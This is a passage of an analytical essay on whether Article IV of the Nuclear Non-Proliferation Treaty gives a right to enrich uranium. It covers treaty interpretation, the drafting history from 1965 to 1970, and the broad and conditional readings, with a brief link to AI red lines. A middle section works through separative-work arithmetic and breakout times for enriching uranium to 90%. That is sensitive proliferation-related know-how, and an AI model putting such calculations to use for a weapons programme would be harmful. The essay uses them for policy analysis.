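# The right to peaceful nuclear use in the Non-Proliferation Treaty: rival readings, and what they imply for AI red lines

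## What Article IV says, and why enrichment is the hard case

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, and nearly every state has joined it. Article IV protects an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Governments have argued since the 1960s about whether that right covers uranium enrichment, which can produce both reactor fuel and material for a bomb. Iran and many developing countries hold that it does. Western governments and scholars mostly hold that it does so only under certain conditions, or not at all. No court or treaty body has settled the matter. Governments that try to agree on AI red lines, meaning behaviours or uses of AI that an agreement would prohibit outright, may likewise face states that claim a right to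 develop the technology.

### The exchange of promises

The NPT sorts its members into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state and has renounced the bomb. The text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, the edition of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, has eleven articles, and five of them contain the core of the bargain:

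- Article I: nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help non-nuclear-weapon states get them.
- Article II: non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or to seek help in making them.
- Article III: non-nuclear-weapon states accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities, and every party exports nuclear material and specialised equipment to them only under such inspection.
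- Article IV: all parties keep their right to peaceful nuclear energy and undertake to make exchange in that field easier.
- Article VI: all parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament.

The heaviest duties fall on the states without nuclear weapons. Those states received Articles IV and VI in return, which helps explain why they guard Article IV so closely.

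### Article IV, phrase by phrase

Article IV has two paragraphs. The first is a single sentence about what a state may do for itself, and the second covers what states owe one another.

Article IV opens with the words "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting". Lawyers call this a savings clause, wording that keeps a new agreement from disturbing something that already exists. The NPT therefore does not create the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, traces that right to the wider sovereign right of states to use natural resources for their own ends, and concludes that the treaty neither grants nor enlarges it. Goodman worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for thirty years, so his reading comes from inside a supplier government. On this view, a state does not need the other parties to grant it the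 right to build a reactor, but it also gains no new claim against them. The clause also applies only to "this Treaty". When the UN Security Council orders a state to stop something, it acts under the UN Charter, which Article IV does not mention.

In ordinary English, an "inalienable" right is one that its holder cannot give away and others cannot take. That is hard to reconcile with the conditions Article IV attaches to the right in the same sentence. One way to do so is to read the conditions as limits on what the right covers, so that a state that breaches them is not exercising the right at all. Goodman reads Article IV this way, and concludes that it does not protect a programme that operates in secret or produces weapons.

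The right is to develop "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". The treaty never mentions "enrichment" or the "fuel cycle" (all the steps from mined uranium to used fuel). "Production" here refers to producing energy, which can be done in a reactor with fuel that somebody else enriched, though it still seems the most likely of the three terms to cover enrichment. Article III is more exact and refers to the production of "special fissionable material", a legal category that includes enriched uranium. The drafters did not repeat that phrase in Article IV, and whether the omission means anything is part of the dispute.

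Article IV's phrase "without discrimination" raises the question of which states may be compared with each other. A rule that let states already enriching uranium continue but barred all others would discriminate on its face. A supplier can reply that it treats customers differently because of their conduct. The article provides no test for distinguishing such treatment from discrimination.

The sentence stating the right sets only one condition, that states exercise it "in conformity with Articles I and II". For a non-nuclear-weapon state, the main constraint is the ban on manufacturing a nuclear weapon, but the treaty does not define "manufacture". The closest thing to a definition comes from William Foster, then head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who told the US Senate that facts indicating that an activity's purpose was to acquire an explosive device would tend to show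 a breach. In Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008), the physicist James Acton points to a less familiar passage of this testimony, in which Foster listed activities that the United States would not regard as violations in themselves, including enrichment under inspection for a peaceful programme. The test is therefore the activity's purpose, which Acton thinks nobody can establish in practice. The condition does not mention Article III, which covers inspections, so states still dispute whether a breach of inspection duties alone takes a programme outside the right. Goodman reads the right as subject to Article III as well.

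The second paragraph obliges all parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, and gives them a right to take part in it. Parties able to do so must also help develop peaceful applications elsewhere, with particular regard to developing areas. Parties disagree about how much the words "fullest possible" require. Many developing countries argue that the phrase entitles them to the whole range of fuel-cycle technology. Most of them belong to the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), a group of some 120 states that was formed by countries that refused to join either Cold War bloc and that negotiates jointly at NPT meetings. According to Goodman, the United States made clear during the negotiations that the undertaking would leave its existing laws and export controls in place and would not compel any supplier to sell.

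### What safeguards do

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, uses to check that states are not moving nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. A state keeps records of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare the records with what they find. The IAEA's model agreement for NPT parties, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, applies safeguards to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, "for the exclusive purpose" of verifying that none of it is used for nuclear explosives.

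The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the official objective of safeguards as the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount with which someone might be able to make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA sets it at 25 kilograms of uranium-235, according to Goldston's *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026). Inspectors cannot stop a government from seizing its own material, but they can alert other governments while there is still time to act. The speed of enrichment therefore matters legally as well as technically.

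Ordinary safeguards are also weakest where a state declares nothing. Many states have therefore accepted an additional protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, and 144 of them also had additional protocols. A finding of non-compliance is a decision by the Board of Governors, the IAEA's 35-member executive body, that a state has breached its safeguards agreement.

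### The arithmetic of enrichment

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, and only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction on its own. Most power reactors need fuel with about 5% uranium-235, while bomb designers prefer more than 90%. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, so plants separate them using the small difference in their mass. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, a May 2026 explainer by the physicist John Holdren, describes the usual method. Operators turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules drift to the wall, and the gas near the axis, now very slightly richer in uranium-235, moves on to the next machine. Because each centrifuge achieves so little, a plant links hundreds or thousands of them in chains called cascades, and the same kind of centrifuge can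 produce reactor fuel or bomb material.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU. The unit is a kilogram of separative work, and as MIT course notes explain, the cost of an enrichment job rises in direct proportion to the number of units it takes. The formula is:

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x / (1 − x))

F is the mass of uranium that goes in (the feed), P the mass of enriched product, and W the mass of depleted waste (the tails). The lowercase letters f, p and w are the share of uranium-235 in each. V is a value function that is zero for an even mixture of the isotopes and grows as a batch approaches purity in either of them. Separative work is the total value of the product and tails minus the value of the feed.

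Making one kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium at 0.711%, with tails at 0.3%, requires (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218.2 kilograms of feed, because the amount of uranium-235 must balance. That leaves about 217.2 kilograms of tails. The values are V(0.9) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869. Multiplying each by its mass gives 1.8 for the product, 1,253.8 for the tails and 1,062.6 for the feed. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives about 193 SWU.

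Suppose the operator starts with the same 218 kilograms of feed but stops at a lower enrichment level. The last column of the table gives the time a single cascade would then need to make one significant quantity at 90%, if it had enough material at that level. It assumes 912 SWU a year, Goldston's estimate for a cascade of 175 Iranian IR-6 centrifuges.

| Enriched to | Uranium remaining | Work done | Share of the work to 90% | Time left for one cascade |
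|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 0% | 5.9 years |
| 3.67% | 26.6 kg | 124 SWU | 64% | 2.1 years |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90% | 7 months |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 SWU | 98% | 7 weeks |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% | none |

Most of the work of enrichment is removing uranium-238, and most of that happens at the start. By the time the uranium reaches 3.67% uranium-235, the ceiling set by the 2015 Iran deal, the plant has discarded nearly nine tenths of the original mass, so little material is left to process. Holdren reaches a similar result for enrichment to 93%, with 71% of the work done by the time the uranium reaches 5% and 97% done by 60%.

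Published estimates for the last stage of enrichment depend on their assumptions. Goldston calculates that bringing all of the roughly 440 kilograms of 60% uranium that Iran held in June 2025 to 90% would take 564 SWU, while Holdren gives about 1,500 SWU to reach 93%. The formula reproduces Goldston's number if the operator discards tails that still contain 20% uranium-235, which wastes uranium but saves time. This is why he estimates 25 days per bomb for one cascade, while the table gives seven weeks. The difference between the two SWU figures is small compared with the initial effort of about 55,000 SWU that both men report.

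A limit on enrichment level therefore constrains a state less than it appears to. The IAEA separates low-enriched from highly enriched uranium at 20%, and the number has a physical basis, since Holdren puts the theoretical threshold for an explosive at about that concentration. But a state with a large stock just under 20% has done nine tenths of the enrichment work for a weapon without breaking any rule about levels. "Weapons-grade", the usual name for 90%, isn't a firm boundary either. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Entering Dangerous, Uncharted Waters* argues that 60% is enough for a fairly compact device. Holdren agrees that it would explode, though in a simple design it would give about a quarter of the yield of the same mass of 90% material.

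The size of a plant does not reliably show whether it is civilian or military either. One large power reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year, which Holdren calculates would take about 2,900 modern commercial centrifuges. The same machines could enrich enough uranium for 15 to 30 simple bombs a year, so a plant built to fuel even one such reactor is far bigger than a weapons programme requires. A small plant may look more suspicious because it cannot fuel a reactor. Holdren estimates that Iran's capacity before June 2025 was 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, too little for its one power reactor, whose fuel Russia supplies anyway. He thinks the most likely explanation is a mixture of a weapons option, insurance against a Russian cut-off and plans for later reactors.

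A workable line has to combine several limits, none of which Article IV specifies. Under the table's assumptions, making a significant quantity of 90% enriched uranium takes about 740 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67%, so a state that holds less must first make more, and inspectors can see it doing so. A cap on the enrichment level therefore depends on caps on the stockpile and the number of centrifuges, and on inspections frequent enough to catch a violation before the state has a significant quantity.

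### Four questions in one phrase

People who disagree about a "right to enrich" are often addressing different questions: whether a state may enrich, whether others must help it, whether others may penalise or prevent it, and whether it can lose the freedom to enrich through misconduct. Answering one does not settle the rest.

Goodman argues that the treaty establishes no explicit right to any particular technology but generally permits a state to enrich so long as it does not use enrichment to make weapons. He bases this more on the prohibitions in Articles I to III, which do not mention enrichment, than on Article IV. He also notes that American negotiators told other governments that safeguarded enrichment was not prohibited, and that the Johnson administration told the Senate the same in 1968. Defenders of the narrow reading, which holds that Article IV gives non-nuclear-weapon states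 no right to enrich, reject even this limited permission. The permission Goodman describes is also weaker than the word "right" suggests. It means that a state does not violate the treaty by enriching under inspection, but it places no duty on anyone else.

The phrase "fullest possible exchange" matters most to the question of whether other states must help. During the drafting, several governments proposed amendments that would have spelled out rights to fuel-cycle technology and duties to supply fuel, but the negotiators did not adopt them. Goodman infers that the vagueness was deliberate and that no holder of enrichment technology has to share it. He adds that cooperation has grown anyway, with IAEA spending on technical assistance rising from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, about 50% more than growth in prices, population and membership can explain. That is a fair answer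 to the charge that suppliers have kept the benefits of nuclear science to themselves, but a weaker one to states that want centrifuges, since the projects he describes are mostly things like cancer therapy and pest control.

*May others penalise or prevent it?* A state can be free to enrich uranium without being protected from how other states react. Goodman finds nothing in the NPT that bars states from imposing export controls or attaching conditions to their cooperation. The Security Council's power to impose sanctions comes from the UN Charter, which is older than the treaty. On the broad reading, Article IV protects every stage of the fuel cycle if it is peaceful and safeguarded, and other states must respect a state's choice to pursue it. Iran has argued on this basis that both sanctions and military strikes violate its rights. Many countries also consider attacks on nuclear facilities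 a violation of the laws of war, which are separate from the NPT, so a state can hold that view whatever it thinks Article IV means.

*Can a state lose the right through misconduct?* Goodman says activities under safeguards are presumed peaceful, but a state that diverts material or works in secret can no longer rely on that presumption. His example is Iran, whose undeclared activities the IAEA confirmed in 2003. But the NPT has no procedure for withdrawing or restoring the right, so it is unclear how long a loss would last or who could end it. It is also open to argument what conduct would trigger a loss. VCDNP (2022), a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, notes that the governing documents use differing terms, which has led to debate about what the provisions on non-compliance mean.

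### The rules for reading a treaty

Articles 31 and 32 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* set out how to interpret a treaty. The Convention dates from 1969, a year after the NPT opened for signature, and does not formally govern earlier treaties. But the rules in those two articles still apply to the NPT as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed the Convention. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, confirmed that the rules are customary law in conclusions reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019).

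Under the general rule in Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter reads a treaty's terms in good faith, in their ordinary meaning, in context, and in the light of the treaty's "object and purpose". Context includes the preamble and the other articles, and Article III of the NPT offers a strong clue about enrichment. It lets parties export equipment for producing special fissionable material to non-nuclear-weapon states "for peaceful purposes", provided that safeguards apply. This is hard to reconcile with a ban on enrichment in those states, though it only permits such exports and does not require them. The treaty's purpose is less helpful because each camp can quote part of the preamble, which warns that the spread of nuclear weapons would raise the danger of nuclear war but also affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available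 to all parties.

Alongside context, the interpreter takes account of other relevant rules of international law, any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning, and later practice that establishes "the agreement of the parties". The Commission's conclusions require the parties to share an understanding that they know of and accept. Silence can amount to acceptance where the circumstances call for some reaction. A practical arrangement that merely lets states get along does not qualify. A decision by a conference of the parties can qualify, even if they adopted it by consensus, provided it expresses agreement in substance about what the treaty means. Practice by only some of the parties, such as suppliers' refusals to sell centrifuges, carries less weight, as a supplementary means of interpretation.

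The drafting record has that lower rank too. Under Article 32, an interpreter may use the preparatory work and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty either to confirm a meaning already reached or to find one where the general rule leaves the text "ambiguous or obscure" or leads to an absurd result. Foster's testimony is early and explicit, and it came from the government that drafted the treaty jointly with the Soviet Union. But it is one government's explanation to its own legislature, and Acton, who published the passage, conceded on Arms Control Wonk that an extra paragraph of Senate testimony hardly settles the issue. Evidence of what the other negotiating governments heard in Geneva, what they asked for, and what they agreed to leave out would be stronger.

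## How Article IV was drafted, 1965 to 1970

Governments negotiated the NPT mainly in Geneva, in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1961. The U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), a long-secret official history, lists the committee's members as five NATO states, five Warsaw Pact states and eight non-aligned states: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). France did not attend, and West Germany, Japan, Spain and Switzerland, which had no seats, submitted written comments.

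The American and Soviet delegates co-chaired the committee and wrote the drafts of the treaty. Attempts to form working groups failed, so the two co-chairmen decided which amendments went into each new draft. When later writers say that the negotiators "rejected" a proposal, they are usually describing a decision by these two governments.

### A right the first drafts left out

*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980) traces Article IV draft by draft. Shaker had watched the process as a member of the Egyptian delegation. Neither the American draft of August 1965 nor the Soviet draft of that September contained an article on peaceful uses. The UN General Assembly asked that year for a treaty with "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and states without nuclear weapons came to see civil nuclear technology as a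 large part of what they were owed.

They grew more insistent after August 1966, when the United States raised the question of peaceful nuclear explosions, the use of nuclear devices for civil engineering. The American plan reserved these for the nuclear-weapon states, and other governments feared that more restrictions would follow. They also worried that inspections would be used for industrial espionage, and that they would depend for fuel on the five nuclear-weapon states, then the only producers of enriched uranium. In April 1967 West Germany's foreign minister, Willy Brandt, told parliament that his country would accept nothing that hindered peaceful use.

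The co-chairmen presented their first version of Article IV on 24 August 1967, in two identical drafts. Mexico had made concrete suggestions for such an article a month earlier, and the American delegate later acknowledged that the idea came from the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. The co-chairmen's version was a single paragraph that affirmed the inalienable right to peaceful nuclear use in the same words as the treaty today. It also gave states a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of information and a right to contribute to the development of peaceful applications, but it did not require any state to help another.

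In January 1968 the co-chairmen moved the inalienable right into its own paragraph, as Mexico had proposed. They also replaced the right to contribute with an obligation on states in a position to do so. Their joint draft of March 1968 did not change Article IV. The remaining changes came in May, during the General Assembly's debate on the treaty in New York. The parties would now "undertake to facilitate" the exchange as well as have the right to take part in it, and the exchange would include equipment and materials.

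Every revision of the second paragraph brought it closer to what states without nuclear weapons demanded. The wording of the right itself, which later became the centre of the dispute, did not change after August 1967.

### What became of the amendments

Shaker's account makes it possible to follow the main proposals individually:

| Proposer and date | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico, September 1967 | A duty to contribute to peaceful nuclear development | Partial success in January 1968, in weaker words |
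| Romania, October 1967 | The words "on a basis of equality" before "without discrimination" | Romania did not pursue it |
| Brazil, October 1967 and February 1968 | A right to nuclear explosives for civil uses | Failure |
| Italy, February 1968 | A paragraph on the supply of nuclear materials and equipment | Failure in March 1968, partial success in May |
| Nigeria, February and March 1968 | An undertaking to facilitate exchange, in place of the right to take part | Failure in March, then success in May alongside the right |
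| Mexico, May 1968 | A "right to access" in addition to the right to take part | No such right in the final text |
| Chile, May 1968 | Attention to less developed countries | Success, as the closing phrase on developing areas |

Mexico's first proposal came closest to obliging suppliers to deliver. It would have given parties in a position to do so "the duty to contribute, according to their ability", to developing the "production, industries, and other applications" of peaceful nuclear energy, especially in states without nuclear weapons. The Mexican delegate called this a true legal obligation, but conceded that it was imperfect and general, and that its practical effect would depend on the will of the nuclear powers. He added that "ability" included legal ability, because private owners held patents on much of the knowledge.

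Even so, three Western governments objected. Canada feared an obligation to meet every request, and Britain thought some countries would expect to get for free what others had worked hard to produce. The United States found the wording too sweeping. The co-chairmen settled on a duty to "co-operate in contributing", which is weaker than a duty to contribute and much weaker than a duty to supply. According to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, a study of declassified American papers, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted reworked versions of Mexico's ideas mainly to build support for the treaty.

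Italy wanted assured access to raw materials and fuel, and India, Pakistan and Tanzania were among the states that backed its proposal, which included enriched uranium. The Americans first replied that the duty to co-operate already covered supply. In May they added only the words "equipment" and "materials" to the exchange clause. To satisfy Italy and others, the Assembly also put a paragraph about signatories' rights into the preamble of its resolution commending the treaty, but that paragraph is not part of the treaty.

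### Who asked for the whole fuel cycle?

Modern accounts disagree about who made the proposal that matters most to the enrichment dispute, a failed demand for the "entire fuel cycle". Henry Sokolski, who directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, has given several versions. *Actually, the NPT doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel* (Sokolski and Squassoni 2025) attributes the demand to "some countries". *NPT Gives Trump a Way to Rally the World Against Iran* (Sokolski 2026) names Mexico alone. *Getting Iran's right to enrich wrong*, which Sokolski wrote a few weeks later, attributes it to several developing nations. Goodman also refers to several countries.

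According to the committee documents that Shaker cites, Mexico, Romania, Brazil and Nigeria proposed formal amendments to Article IV in 1967, and Italy did so in 1968. As Shaker describes these amendments, none explicitly guaranteed the entire fuel cycle. Mexico's came closest by referring to "production" and "industries", but it used those words to describe what others should help to develop. Mexico's amendment was also the only 1967 proposal that the co-chairmen partly adopted in their next draft, and the second half of Article IV's second paragraph grew out of it, so it is misleading to say that the negotiators rejected it.

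The stronger demand may have come from states outside the committee. U.S. Department of State (2018), a later part of the American history, lists a Spanish memorandum among the replies to the January 1968 draft. In September 1968, two months after the treaty opened for signature, Spain told a conference of non-nuclear-weapon states in Geneva that keeping knowledge about slightly enriched uranium secret was contrary to the spirit of Article IV. At the same conference, Switzerland went further and proposed effective access to secret technology, "in particular that relating to uranium enrichment".

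The conference did not adopt the Swiss text either. Switzerland joined Japan and five other European states in backing a milder resolution, which the conference adopted. It asked the nuclear-weapon states to tell the IAEA from time to time whether they could declassify information that had become essential for peaceful uses. This was a clear refusal of a demand, mostly from industrial countries, for enrichment technology, but it came after the treaty text was final.

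### What Sweden, Britain and Burma argued

Sokolski also claims that Swedish, British and Burmese delegates opposed fuel-making because it was too close to bomb-making to count as peaceful. In his April 2026 article he presents this as their explanation for the defeat of Mexico's amendment. The evidence differs for each country.

Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, raised a closely related problem. She described making a bomb as a long ladder with many rungs and asked on which rung a treaty should block the way. She said that prohibiting only the final act "would seem to come late", but that policing political thinking and laboratory research would be difficult and intrusive. She wondered whether the negotiators could find a "middle link". Enrichment is an obvious candidate, though the passage Shaker quotes does not mention it. His footnote dates the speech to 1968, but the numbering of the committee's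 meetings places it in February 1966. That was about a year and a half before Mexico's amendment existed, so she cannot have been explaining its defeat.

Britain's objection to Mexico's proposal in October 1967 was that other countries would expect technology for free. Britain's conduct also suggests that it thought fuel-making could be peaceful. On 4 March 1970, the day before the NPT entered into force, Britain signed an agreement at Almelo with the Netherlands and West Germany to develop and use gas centrifuges together. Neither partner had nuclear weapons, and West Germany had signed the NPT the previous November.

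The American history's contents list includes "Burmese comments" on the August 1967 draft. But Shaker attributes no argument about fuel-making to Burma when he discusses the manufacturing ban or Mexico's amendment, so the part of the claim about Burma remains unconfirmed. Sokolski and Squassoni add that the delegates were assured the treaty would deal with the problem later, and that it never did. Shaker does not report this assurance, though the treaty does lack an answer to Myrdal's question.

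### What Washington told the Senate and other governments

William Foster's 1968 testimony to the Senate came closest to defining "manufacture". He declined to give a full definition but offered examples. Building a prototype bomb would count, as would producing components usable only in a bomb. He exempted peaceful enrichment and stockpiles of nuclear material, but only "so long as these activities were safeguarded under Article III". He took the same view of power reactors fuelled with plutonium.

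Foster attached two reservations. He said that enrichment was not a violation "per se", so other facts about a programme could make it one. He also said that safeguards would help to allay suspicion but would not by themselves settle whether an activity complied. He was interpreting a prohibition, so readers who cite him for a guaranteed right read too much into his answer.

Goodman writes that the United States told other governments the same thing during the negotiations, but the page of Shaker's history that he cites gives only the Senate answer. The preceding page describes a memorandum of November 1967 in which Switzerland told the co-chairmen that it understood the ban on manufacture not to cover enrichment, plutonium extraction or fuel element production for civil purposes, and noted that they could confirm this. Shaker records no joint reply.

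Other American statements point in the same direction as Foster's. Washington began its written answers to its allies by explaining that the treaty dealt only with what it prohibited, not with what it permitted, and the American delegate in Geneva conceded that whatever the treaty did not specifically prohibit was allowed. Neither statement mentions enrichment, so someone who considers enrichment an early stage of manufacture could accept both. In less public papers, which the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, published with *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, American officials warned that a state could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" under the treaty, then withdraw and quickly acquire weapons. They saw much the same danger that Sokolski describes, and they thought the treaty allowed it.

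American officials described the duty to exchange technology more generously in New York than at home. The US delegate presented the final wording in May 1968 and described it as a right of non-nuclear powers and "a commitment to action by nuclear Powers" and by others in a position to contribute. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a Senate committee that states needed to co-operate only as far as they were in a position to, and that they might expect something in return. The American reservation about export laws, which Goodman takes from the official history, also covered intellectual property.

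The two messages are compatible if the duty requires suppliers to co-operate but lets them choose the goods and the terms. The New York statement probably deserves more weight than Seaborg's, because it went to the governments deciding whether to accept the text. It still did not promise any particular technology.

### What a rejected amendment proves

Goodman and Sokolski draw different conclusions from the failed amendments. Goodman infers that no supplier has to share enrichment technology. Sokolski infers that states without nuclear weapons have no right to enrich, and that the negotiators did not regard fuel-making as peaceful.

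Goodman's inference is sound. Mexico asked for a duty, three governments explained on the record why they would not accept a broad one, and the final wording is weaker than Mexico's. The text also omits the right of access that Mexico later requested. A lawyer who argued today that "fullest possible exchange" obliges a supplier to deliver centrifuges would be claiming something that states sought in 1967 and 1968 but did not obtain.

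The inference from these rejected amendments to a ban on enrichment is much weaker. The amendments would have provided help or guarantees, and refusing to guarantee something does not forbid it. If a state was free to enrich before it joined the NPT, it keeps that freedom unless a provision of the treaty removes it, and the only serious candidate is the ban on manufacture in Article II.

The co-chairmen also refused some proposals whose substance they did not oppose. Egypt wanted Article II to forbid non-nuclear-weapon states to help one another build nuclear weapons. The Americans and Soviets refused, saying that such help would already violate the treaty. Shaker, whose own delegation had proposed the amendment, still thought the refusal left a loophole, but nobody would conclude from it that the drafters approved of such help. Canada likewise thought that Romania's phrase "on a basis of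 equality" added nothing to "without discrimination". The Italian and Nigerian proposals that failed in March 1968 partly succeeded in May, which suggests that the earlier refusals had as much to do with bargaining as with principle.

Brazil's amendment is the best comparison for those who argue that rejecting a proposed right meant prohibiting the activity. Brazil wanted a right to peaceful nuclear explosives and did not get it, and the treaty does forbid such devices to states without nuclear weapons. But that prohibition comes from the words "other nuclear explosive devices" in Article II. The drafters were able to ban a technology with civil uses explicitly, and they wrote no comparable words about enrichment.

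The Soviet draft of 1965 would have forbidden states without nuclear weapons to "prepare for the manufacture" of them. That phrase, which prompted Myrdal's question about the rungs of the ladder, might well have covered enrichment, but the final treaty leaves it out. Anyone who reads the refusal of Mexico's amendment as a ban would, by the same reasoning, have to read this omission as legalising every preparation short of manufacture. The omission may only mean that the drafters found the phrase too vague, and the same caution should apply to Mexico's amendment.

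The drafts of Article III are better evidence, because they show what the co-chairmen were willing to write. A Soviet text of September 1967, reproduced in the State Department's history, applied safeguards to nuclear material "whether it is being produced, processed or used". It also included an early draft of Article III's clause on exporting equipment for such production, and American officials noted with approval that the Soviets had accepted the substance of the American version. Both powers were therefore planning for inspectors to check such production in states that, on the narrow reading, could not lawfully carry it out.

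From the same record, defenders of the broad reading can cite the steady strengthening of the second paragraph, the American "commitment to action", and the Italian delegate's description of Article IV as an attempt to codify a new human right. None of this identifies enrichment as part of the guarantee. Ireland's delegate also observed in September 1968 that the article gave no absolute guarantee that all states would share the benefits equitably.

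Under the Vienna Convention, drafting history ranks below the text and can be used to confirm a meaning or resolve an ambiguity. On the duty to supply, the history confirms what "facilitate" and "co-operate" already suggest. On enrichment, an interpreter would first have to find the word "manufacture" ambiguous. Most of the available evidence then supports reading the treaty as permitting enrichment under safeguards.

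The evidence for that permission is uneven, however. Goodman treats American statements as authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty together and jointly decided how to answer amendments. Egypt's delegate said something similar in the committee when he accepted the co-chairmen's clarifications of Articles I and II, but both co-chairmen had made those statements in front of the other delegations, whereas Foster was answering the Senate. Silence in the record proves little either way, because the subject was not a priority for everyone. *Selected Key Documents from UK State Papers* remarks on how little attention the negotiators paid to Article IV compared with safeguards and nuclear sharing in NATO.

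## Three readings of the right and the arguments for each

The drafting record favours a permission to enrich under safeguards, but few governments now rely on that record alone. They argue from the words of Article IV, the dangers of the technology and the conduct of particular states. Their positions fall into three readings. On the broad reading, the treaty protects the whole fuel cycle. On the narrow reading, it gives no right to enrich. On the conditional reading, which lies between these two, a state may enrich only while it keeps its other duties, and the treaty does not guarantee that it will be able to.

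### The broad reading

Iran gave its fullest recent account of the right in a working paper for the other NPT parties, *The inalienable right to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy* (2024). Iran says the right applies to "all areas of nuclear activities and technology", including enrichment and reprocessing (the separation of plutonium from used fuel). It concludes that suppliers should lift every restriction on nuclear transfers to a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, and that they may not withhold technology because they consider it sensitive. It also concludes that nobody should limit a party's rights "based on allegations of non-compliance", and that nuclear installations should be safe from attack in all circumstances.

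The same paper calls for a total ban on nuclear trade with states outside the treaty, which in practice is aimed at Israel. Iran therefore regards supply as a benefit of membership, but the freedom to run a fuel cycle as something states have whether or not they join. In Iran's general debate speech to the 2026 review conference, *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi*, Najafi (2026) called the fuel cycle an "inherent right" and accused the United States of trying to force Iran to abandon it.

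Iran claims support from other states, citing a working paper by the Non-Aligned Movement. By Iran's account, the paper includes a full national fuel cycle in each state's sovereign right to set its own energy policy. Russia, a nuclear-weapon state, takes nearly the same view. In *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, its delegate told the 2026 conference that the treaty does not restrict the fuel cycle, or the quantity or enrichment level of a party's material. The only requirements he recognised were that states keep the material out of weapons and under safeguards.

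Russia has applied this to Iran. In June 2025 its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said that the US demand for zero enrichment went against the NPT, according to Press TV's *US call for zero enrichment in Iran against NPT; threatens global peace* (2025). In October 2026 the US ambassador to the UN said that Iran had broken the rules by enriching to 60% without a credible civilian purpose. Ulyanov replied that Iran had no obligation to give up its nuclear programme, which he called its "inalienable right", as Mehr News Agency reported. Russia also has a commercial interest in open nuclear trade. Kondratenkov counted more than 20 Russian reactors under construction abroad, two of them in Iran. He promised to share Russian experience but did not accept a duty to supply enrichment plants.

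The legal scholar Daniel Joyner offers the most developed theory for this side, summarised in Arms Control Law's *Scope, Meaning and Juridical Implication of the NPT Article IV(1) Inalienable Right* (2013). He argues for a "full, free-standing right" in two stages. The first applies the *Lotus* principle, named after a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. He argues that no rule prohibits fuel-cycle work, so it is lawful, provided that a non-nuclear-weapon state makes no explosive device and has a safeguards agreement.

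That establishes only a freedom, and Joyner wants to show that other states must respect it. He argues that more than 190 parties have recognised an inalienable right, which he interprets as including enrichment. He takes this as a sign that the right is one of the fundamental rights of states, and he holds that everyone else has a duty not to seriously prejudice such rights. He gives this duty the rank of *jus cogens*, the small class of rules from which states may not depart even by treaty. He concludes that the Security Council's 2006 order to Iran to stop enriching was void, a claim that depends on the UN Charter as well as on Article IV.

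### The conditional reading

A few weeks after that order, Perkovich, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, answered the Iranian case in *Defining Iran's Nuclear Rights* (2006). He accepts that Iran has a right to peaceful nuclear energy and can expect co-operation in exercising it. He finds that the treaty neither explicitly grants a right to enrichment technology nor specifically prohibits that technology. In his view, every nuclear right in the treaty depends on obeying the ban on acquiring weapons, and a state that prevents inspectors from verifying its compliance cannot demand the full benefit of the right.

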